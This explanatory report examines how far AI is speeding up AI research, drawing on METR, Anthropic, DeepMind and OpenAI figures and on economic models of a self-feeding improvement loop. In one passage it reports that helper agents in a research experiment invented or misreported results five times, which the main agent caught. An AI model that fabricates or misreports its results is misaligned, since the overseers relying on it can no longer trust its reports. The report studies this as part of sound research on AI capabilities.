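A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4× speed-up. Anthropic calls the newer models superhuman at this part of research, which seems fair for this task. The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against treating it as a real-world training speed-up. By comparison, AlphaEvolve saved only 1% on Gemini's real training runs.

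METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which people did this kind of work with AI. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up from changing the model. No one in the pilot worked without AI, so it cannot show the total benefit of using AI.

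Agents were weaker at a broader task. In PostTrainBench, an agent receives a small model that has only been pretrained and trains it further to do well on a chosen benchmark. Clark reports that as of April 2026 the best agents scored 25% to 28%, while the versions released by the models' developers scored 51%. Some agents also stopped before their time ran out, and the benchmark's operators had to keep prompting GPT-5.5 to continue.

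### Interpreting the result

The two rejected papers failed mainly because the agents drew broad conclusions from small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, although they had money left for larger ones. One agent tested a few signals inside a model for tabular data and concluded that no useful signal of that kind existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

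AI reviewers identified much of this. Kirgis and colleagues had the agents send their drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. It never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and its last review of the tabular-data paper made nearly the same objection as Nguyen. But it listed serious flaws alongside trivial ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

If AI can recognise bad research more reliably than it can produce good research, developers could use its reviews as the missing grader for reinforcement learning. The experiment can't show whether that would work, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well.

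Kirgis and colleagues searched the agents' logs for faked or misrepresented experiments and found no significant cases in the final papers. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught each case.

METR's November update included another test of judgement, in which models scored philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that they did worse than people. Scoring arguments is very different from reading a training curve, but both require weighing evidence to reach a judgement that no program can check.

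### Deciding what to do next

Anthropic has compared Claude models' choices of what to do next in research with those of its own researchers. It examined real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a model had scored poorly on a benchmark. It found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour. Claude models were given only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which was also shown how the session turned out, judged whether the proposal or the researcher's choice was better. It rated the proposal better in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025 and in 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

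In each of these moments the researcher had made a poor choice, so a model only had to improve on a known mistake. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won about 20% of the time.

A model in charge of a project would face both kinds of moment without knowing which was which. Suppose every moment is one kind or the other, and a share *s* are detours. The model would then beat the researcher in 0.64*s* + 0.20(1 − *s*) of cases, which exceeds one half only if *s* is above 68%. On these figures, handing over the decisions would help only if researchers were going wrong more than two-thirds of the time. This calculation is rough because real sessions also contain middling choices, but it shows that the 64% alone is weak evidence about who should decide.

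A model like this can still be useful as a second opinion if the researcher can tell when to follow its suggestions. The rise from 51% to 64% is good evidence of progress, since both models were tested on the same moments. Anthropic ran the second test to check whether the judge simply preferred Claude's suggestions, and the 20% figure makes that unlikely.

Agents handle the bigger decisions in a whole project less well. The agent working on tabular data considered six approaches and rejected them all in the first fourteen hours. It had about 110 hours left and could have started again with a fresh helper agent, but instead it wrote a paper about why the approaches failed, though the assignment did require a paper and gave no option to report that the project had failed.

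The agents also managed their resources badly. Both Opus 4.8 runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent, though the agents could check the balance at any time. GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, used up its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one properly. The agents also followed their instructions less closely as the days passed, and both main papers exceeded the page limit. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that extra weeks would have helped.

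### How long a task can AI complete?

The best-known summary of these abilities is METR's time horizon, which expresses what a model can do as a length of human work. METR has skilled people do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. Models then attempt the same tasks. In the standard version, a curve relates a model's chance of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*:

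*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. If *b* were 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed at 80% of three-hour tasks. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself works, which may be much less.

By this measure, progress has been very fast. Anthropic cites horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the November update put GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, with the horizon doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Estimates of the doubling time vary with the period and the tasks. METR's January revision of the measure put it at 89 days since 2024 (METR, 2026).

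The measure has become less precise as the models have improved. Few of the tasks take a person several days, so the test can't measure how good a model is once it passes nearly all of them. For the longest tasks, METR often has to estimate the human time because nobody has been timed doing them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written after Cotra joined METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 12-hour result.

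Two reanalyses suggest that the trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. In one of them, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in those times as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which the reanalysis did not test.

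Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned the shape of the time-horizon curve. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases, so a steady doubling time need not mean steady progress.

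A bigger problem is that benchmark tasks are tidier than research. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that agents do much worse when graders judge their work as a whole. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style estimates of time horizons at an 80% success rate with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam inferred the METR-style estimates from the models' scores on another index, which may explain some of the gap, but a factor of 33 is too large to dismiss.

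METR responded in November by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Experts took days to judge a single open-ended project, so Kirgis and colleagues could study only two. Meanwhile, new models keep arriving. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, it relied partly on a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. It found the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks that a program can check. It thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI R&D, but was uncertain about this.

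### The research cycle, step by step

In the table below, "automated" means AI usually does the work and people mainly set the goal and check the outcome. "Partly automated" means AI contributes a good deal but often needs a person to redirect it. The last row covers the decision to use a result in a full-size model, which comes after the research. At OpenAI, people still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

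| Step | What AI does | What people still do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a problem | Suggests options, with poor results in METR's test | Set priorities and define the task | Human-led |
| Propose an idea | Produces sensible first hypotheses, and many variations when there is a score | Supply the rare major ideas, and new approaches when the first ones fail | Partly automated |
| Write the code | Writes most of it, including for loosely specified tasks | Set the goal, review changes and handle some of the hardest code | Automated |
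| Run and repair the experiment | Launches jobs, monitors them and fixes most faults | Direct the experiments and provide access and compute | Automated |
| Interpret the result | Analyses data and finds many flaws in drafts | Judge which flaws matter and whether the evidence supports the claim | Partly automated |
| Choose the next experiment | Often improves on a poor human choice, but seldom on a good one | Make most of the choices and decide when to take advice | Partly automated |
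| Abandon or restart a project | Makes small changes of course but rarely starts again | Recognise a dead end and redirect the remaining time and money | Human-led |
| Scale up or release a model | Supplies test results | Decide whether to go ahead | Human-led |

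## How much has AI sped up AI research so far?

The best outside estimate is that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had before October 2025, and that AI caused most of the difference. Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in the same month that its own progress had not sped up significantly. The companies may really differ, but people also use "speed-up" for four different things:

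1. Code written: how many lines of code an engineer produces.
2. Researcher output: how much a researcher gets done across the whole job, including thinking, reading and talking to colleagues.
3. Research pace: how fast an organisation finds improvements, which also depends on its compute for experiments.
4. Capability growth: how fast the models get better, which also depends on the compute that goes into training them.

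A large gain in code usually shrinks with each step down this list, because each step adds something AI has sped up less or not at all.

### Anthropic's code and staff estimates

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. That share is weak evidence of a speedup, because a company could reach it without producing more code than before. The volume of code is better evidence. According to Anthropic, lines merged per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. They began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code as well as suggest it, and by the second quarter of 2026 had reached eight times the 2024 level.

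Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Some of the code is also for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer, and the engineer in charge estimated a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic had been putting this work off, so it would not otherwise have paid for those four years of labour.

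In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 employees on its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most of the work they took on only because they had AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, though it finds a severalfold gain plausible for many of its technical staff.

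Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes Anthropic for not explaining what it had asked or how long people spent answering. METR (2026) also criticized a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, which it thought provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people are bad at answering such questions accurately.

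### From eight times the code to research pace

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much extra research an eightfold rise in code would produce. The analysis is Kwa's own, and some colleagues at METR disagree with it. It starts from a standard formula in economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

*Y* = *c*^β × *n*^(1 − β)

Here *Y* is what a researcher achieves, *c* is the amount of code, *n* is the amount of all other work, and β is the share of working time spent coding before AI. If *n* stays the same and code rises by a factor *M*, then *Y* rises by a factor *M*^β. Kwa sets β at one half, roughly the median of what people considered reasonable when asked. An eightfold rise in code therefore multiplies *Y* by the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

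Extra code may achieve little if other research work can't keep up, so Kwa varied σ, which measures how easily coding can substitute for that work. The Cobb-Douglas formula is the case where σ equals 1.

| How easily coding replaces other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not easily (σ = 0.5) | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75× |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
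| Easily (σ = 2) | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |

The uplift hardly changes between rows because every row is fitted to the same eightfold rise in code. If coding is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time on it as it gets faster, so an eightfold rise requires an enormous speed-up in coding, which frees many hours for other work. If coding is a good substitute, researchers spend most of their time on it, so a smaller speed-up per hour produces the same rise.

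The result depends much more on β, which Kwa keeps at one half for simplicity. If coding took up 30% of research time before AI, the uplift would be 1.9, and at 70% it would be 4.3.

To get from a researcher's output to an organisation's pace, Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which researches AI safety:

research pace = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

With compute unchanged, an uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. By the same formula, the fourfold output that Anthropic's staff reported would have more than doubled the pace. Yet Anthropic said in April that AI was "well short" of doing so, which suggests that the staff's estimate was too high or that the formula overweights labour.

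The formula also shows why faster research alone is not evidence of help from AI. Kwa says compute is tripling every year, which would multiply the pace of research by about 1.6 each year even if researchers worked no faster.

### Longer code and less useful code

Kwa's calculation treats a line of code from 2026 as equal to one from 2024, but AI tends to write longer code for the same job. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, developers wrote about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI. That estimate comes from only ten people using much older models, and its 95% confidence interval is 1.22 to 2.57. If the same ratio held at Anthropic, the eightfold rise would shrink to about 4.4-fold.

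AI probably also speeds up work on unimportant code more than work on important code. When Kwa allowed for this, the uplift fell from 2.8 to between 2.3 and 2.7. Correcting for longer code as well lowered it to between 1.84 and 2.08. By Greenblatt's formula, that would make research about 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast as before.

Kwa doubts that longer code explains much more than a factor of two in the increase in output per person. Output per person was already 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI wrote most of the code. It then rose to 5.8 times and 8 times in the next two quarters, although the newer models did not seem to write much wordier code.

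Code that works but hardly matters is a harder problem. Kwa's colleagues at METR now build things they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks. Suppose that AI code is 1.5 times as long as human code and half of it is nearly useless. The eightfold rise would then be equivalent to a rise of about 2.7-fold, and the researcher's uplift would be only 1.6. The average also covers everyone who contributes code, including people who work on products, so it may not describe researchers well.

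The uplift could also be higher, because the calculation assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI also made the other half of the job 1.3 times as productive, the uncorrected estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Overall, Kwa guesses that the uplift from coding agents alone is about 2.5. That seems reasonable, but nobody outside Anthropic has the data to check how much of the new code is useful.

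### Can developers judge their own speed?

Kwa also assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, and survey estimates rely on researchers knowing how productive they are. METR's early-2025 trial is a good reason to doubt both assumptions. Experienced open-source developers submitted real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

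Some of the developers were new to the tools, and the models were far weaker than today's, so the measured slowdown is out of date. But the developers thought the tools sped them up, and people who enjoy working with AI could still overestimate how much it helps, or spend more time on code than is useful.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, and that confidence interval also included no effect.

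But by then, many developers did not want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The trial therefore missed many of the cases where AI helps most. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger but considers the data very weak evidence of its size.

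### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In principle, measuring the models themselves avoids having to judge people's productivity. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt so far. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29 with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

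Anthropic gave METR unusual but limited access. It shared scores for unreleased models, but METR could not freely use those models or search the company's systems (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR estimates that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

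The interval does not include uncertainty about how to do the analysis, and other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offered two possible reasons. One is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do, so comparing its models with theirs may hide some real improvement. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

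Including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). With public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, and that the rate of progress did not otherwise change.

dprkay's Shortform (2026) on LessWrong replots the index to test a similar idea, and a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the data quite well. METR's data do not support a jump on its own, but a jump with a smaller acceleration would mean that part of the 1.9 was a one-off gain. The index also has no natural unit. "Twice as fast" means twice as many points a year, and a point near the top of the scale may not represent the same improvement as one lower down.

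METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and it thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. If the 80% figure is right, AI alone would have raised the rate of progress to about 1.7 times its previous level.

Readers can't check that share because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it, as Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic withheld most of what METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose that there were redactions and to state its broad conclusions. It says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have settled the matter.

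In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below a factor of two, although Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold.

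### Google DeepMind's steady trend

In October 2026, the news site Decrypt reported that Google DeepMind had found AI had not significantly sped up its progress. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organisational investment.

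Seven weeks later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to say the opposite in an interview, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026), which reports the interview, describes this as AI helping scientists design, train, debug and improve its successors, a much weaker meaning than full automation.

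Both statements can be true. If improvements get harder to find, a company needs more and more research effort just to keep up its old rate of progress. AI could provide a large part of that extra effort, and the capability index would keep rising at the same rate when it would otherwise have slowed. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer models in mind or been promoting the company's work, and a remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend.

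### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) released the company's record of pretraining loss and argued that developers should use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards.

Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Researchers calculate it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each fragment of a test text, then averaging the results (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Lower scores are better. A model that always gave the correct fragment a 50% chance would score 0.69, and one that always gave it 60% would score 0.51.

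OpenAI tested all 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, on the same text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The probability that a model typically gave to the right fragment of text therefore used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to training compute, would suggest a slowdown.

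The sevenfold figure is so high largely because progress was slow in the earlier period. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly in those years, but mostly through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Loss has recently fallen only about three or four times as fast as its average rate over the whole record.

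gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that needs no acceleration from AI. OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of saved-up human research at once. It could also use a great deal of compute that it had not yet put into a large pretraining run. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition, and that is close to where the line bends. The explanation is plausible but unproven, and it does not rule out that AI also helped.

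The record could also be partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI changed how its models split text into fragments when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, which may distort comparisons between models from before and after the change. The sample of test text is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from the measurement.

Even an accurate loss curve covers only one stage of a model's development. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in response. It notes that loss is good for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining but leaves out reinforcement learning. This may be why broader indices of capability do not show the same bend. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports another hypothesis,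 which METR offered in December, that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer output, so better prediction need not raise benchmark scores equally.

OpenAI has also measured its staff's use of AI, and Udinmwen reports that some of its researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. That spending shows how highly OpenAI values the agents' work, but the resulting research could be worth more or less than it cost.

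### Three times as fast or ten?

Anthropic's 1.9 and Kwa's 1.8 measure different things, though the numbers are close. Kwa estimated the pace of research from the amount of code, while METR measured capability growth. Training compute also contributes to capability, so the pace of research would have to more than double to double capability growth on its own.

Cotra works backwards from METR's finding to its implications for researchers, starting with how much faster the company must find better algorithms. If algorithms used to account for half of capability growth and compute for the other half, the rate of algorithmic progress must triple for capability growth to double. If algorithms accounted for two-thirds, the rate must rise 2.5-fold. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated in recent years, which favours the 2.5-fold figure.

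The second step estimates the labour uplift from the speedup in algorithmic progress. If experiment compute and labour matter equally, research pace rises with the square root of the labour uplift, so the uplift is the square of the speedup. Cotra uses a speedup of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about METR's estimate and AI's share of the credit, and this gives a labour uplift of four to nine times. Because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra guesses that the current uplift may be about ten times. This would be like giving every researcher ten days for each calendar day, which is worth much more than having ten times as many staff.

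Anthropic employees have informally reported an uplift of about 12 with internal models. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good, but METR's trial is a reason to give it little weight.

These estimates are far above Kwa's 2.5. The gap may be partly due to timing, because Kwa used data from the second quarter of 2026 and METR's assessment ran until late October. Kwa also left out work other than coding, where AI may help a great deal. But much of the gap could come from the choice of capability estimate. When METR included all developers, it found that capability growth rose only 1.4-fold. With that figure, Cotra's two steps would give a labour uplift of about 2.6 to 3.2, close to Kwa's result, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. A modest difference in the estimated benchmark trend can therefore change the estimated speedup of Anthropic's researchers from about threefold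 to tenfold.

The contrast with Google DeepMind is harder to explain, since both companies used broad measures of capability. Their indices differed, and a steady trend on one could look like an acceleration on the other. DeepMind also assessed itself, while METR examined Anthropic from outside. But the companies may be at different stages. AI writes most of the code at both, and Anthropic may rely on it more for the rest of the research, or may have had stronger models internally. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, so METR's result surprised even people who follow the subject closely.

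## When would the loop feed itself instead of fading out?

The loop would feed itself if each improvement sped up AI research more than using up the easy ideas slowed it down. Cunningham and colleagues expressed this as a condition that researchers can check against data. In September 2026 they estimated that the loop was a little over half as strong as it would need to be, and probably getting stronger.

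Replacing every researcher with AI would not be enough on its own to make the loop feed itself. If a company with 1,000 researchers switched to AI systems that do the work of 10,000, its research would get a large one-time speedup. After that, the pace would depend on whether each new model's gains in research ability make up for the harder problems that remain.

### The Jones model

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it has three quantities:

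- *A* is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much training compute to reach the same capability.
- *L* is research labour.
- *Ȧ* ("A-dot") is the flow of new improvements, meaning how much *A* rises in a given period.

A common version of the model is:

*Ȧ* = *L*^λ × *A*^ε

Here λ sets how much extra labour helps. The exponent ε is the elasticity of new improvements with respect to *A*, which is the percentage change in *Ȧ* when *A* rises by 1% and labour stays the same. Past discoveries can raise ε by giving researchers better tools, or lower it by leaving only the difficult ideas.

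Growth speeds up only if ε is above 1, which is a demanding requirement. The growth rate is *Ȧ* divided by *A*, so once *A* is ten times as high, new improvements must be ten times as large just to keep the same percentage growth. In general, the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(ε − 1). The table shows how much a small change in ε matters.

| Elasticity | Growth rate after a tenfold rise in *A* (start = 1) | After a second tenfold rise | Length of the tenth tenfold rise, if the first takes a year |
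|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 63 years |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 1.2 | 1.58 | 2.51 | 6 days |

At 0.8, algorithms keep improving, but each tenfold rise takes 58% longer than the one before. At 1.2, infinitely many tenfold rises would take about 2.7 years in total, which is an intelligence explosion in the strict sense.

In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the elasticity has been well below 1, and companies have needed ever more research effort to keep growth steady. Cunningham and colleagues report that studies of software and AI algorithms also put it below 1. So algorithmic progress would slow down if the number of human researchers stayed fixed and they had no help from AI.

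### Adding AI to the research team

The next version of the model adds AI capability, *C*, which depends on algorithmic efficiency and training compute. Training compute stays fixed for now. Since capable AI also helps to find improvements, a better algorithm now affects later research in two ways. It changes how hard the next idea is to find, as in the Jones model, and it produces a more capable AI researcher. Growth in *A* sustains its own acceleration when the two effects add up to more than one:

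ε(*Ȧ*, *A*) + ε(*Ȧ*, *C*) × ε(*C*, *A*) > 1

- ε(*Ȧ*, *A*) is the Jones elasticity, now with AI capability as well as labour unchanged.
- ε(*C*, *A*) is the percentage rise in capability from a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency.
- ε(*Ȧ*, *C*) is the percentage rise in new improvements from a 1% rise in capability.

Suppose the Jones elasticity is 0.4. A 1% rise in efficiency raises capability by 0.8%, and each 1% of capability raises the flow of improvements by 0.5%, so AI contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Adding the Jones elasticity gives a total of 0.8, and growth fades. If AI became twice as useful to research, so that 1% more capability brought 1% more improvements, the total would be 1.2 and growth would accelerate, even though ideas would be just as hard to find.

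Full automation is not part of the condition. It would probably raise ε(*Ȧ*, *C*), because AI would no longer have to wait for people, but the total could still be below one. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* applies a similar threshold of one to a whole research organisation.

### How Cunningham and colleagues got 15%

Some of these elasticities are hard to measure, so Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experiment compute into one quantity, research effort. They can then rewrite the condition as a product of three terms:

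(return to research) × (effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of efficiency) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The researchers used a 2024 estimate that efficiency triples every year. Staff numbers and experiment compute at AI companies were also growing roughly threefold a year, so they set the return at 1. At that value, each 1% rise in efficiency makes further progress harder, and a company needs 1% more research effort to keep efficiency growing at the same rate.

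For the last term, the researchers measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Across past models, 1% more training compute was associated with a score about 0.065 points higher, so ten times the compute was associated with a score about 15 points higher. The researchers assumed that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.

A 1% rise in efficiency adds 0.065 points of capability. For the loop to feed itself, those 0.065 points must add 1% to research effort, so a full point must add about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

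The threshold is uncertain because there is little evidence for each input. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, covering every stage of development, in which algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year. With the same growth in effort, that would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%. Their 9% estimate of AI's current contribution would then be high enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

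Effort may also have grown faster than the calibration assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. If those agents accounted for a tenth of research spending, effort would have grown about 1.7 times as fast as assumed, and the threshold would be closer to 27%. But algorithmic progress may have sped up too, which would lower the threshold again.

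It is also doubtful that better algorithms are equivalent to more compute. In a 2025 study that the paper discusses, Gundlach and colleagues found that pretraining algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If the best ideas help only in ever larger training runs, they would raise capability less in a company whose compute had stopped growing, and the threshold would be higher.

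### Eth and Davidson's estimates

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, approach the problem through the return to research, *r*. This is the number of times the efficiency of some kind of software doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. If efficiency doubles twice, *r* is 2.

In their simplest case, AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, which doubles research effort. The last two terms of the product above then multiply to 1, so progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at exactly 1, so on their figures, full automation in this simple case would keep the growth rate constant.

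The available estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises the set that Eth and Davidson draw on, in which *r* is about 0.8 for Stockfish, a leading chess engine, and about 1.4 for computer vision. Stockfish has an unusually detailed record of progress, but a chess engine is not much like a language model. Eth and Davidson think it plausible that feedback would overcome diminishing returns once AI had automated the research.

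This does not contradict the earlier finding that the Jones elasticity is below 1, because *r* also depends on how much progress extra effort produces. If the Jones elasticity is 0.5 and a 1% rise in effort raises the flow of improvements by 0.7%, then *r* is 0.7 / (1 − 0.5), or 1.4. Progress in such a field would slow down with a fixed workforce but speed up if the workforce grew in step with the software.

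Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, consider the evidence for increasing returns suggestive but very uncertain. They say the data are weak and the models behind the estimates are probably wrong in important ways. Because *r* is so close to 1, even a modest error could reverse the conclusion.

### How they got 9%

The remaining term is how much research effort a more capable AI adds. Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no direct evidence for it, so they made a rough estimate from the history of coding agents. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff had by then reported a fourfold uplift. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points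 is about 9% per point, since the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09.

The researchers think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. The staff were also describing a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the uplift and the 16 points do not quite match. METR's doubts about surveys of this kind apply here too. Technical workers in a METR survey, which the paper also cites, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points.

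The staff's figure also can't be compared directly with the 15% threshold, because they described their own output and the threshold refers to total research effort. If experiment compute matters as much as labour, a fourfold rise in output only doubles total effort. The next table applies this correction to the staff's figure and to the estimates by Kwa and Cotra.

| Researcher uplift over 16 points | Gain per point, counting labour only | Gain per point, if compute matters equally |
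|---|---|---|
| 2.5× (Kwa) | 6% | 3% |
| 4× (Anthropic's staff) | 9% | 4% |
| 10× (Cotra) | 15% | 7% |

After the correction, all three are well below 15%. But the percentage gain per point probably wasn't steady, since early coding agents helped little and recent ones help a lot. Suppose the first eight points brought a gain of 1.2 times and the last eight a further gain of about 3.3 times, making up the fourfold total. The recent gain would then be about 16% per point, counting labour only, and the loop would be roughly at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues make the same point with older models, noting that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They therefore do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

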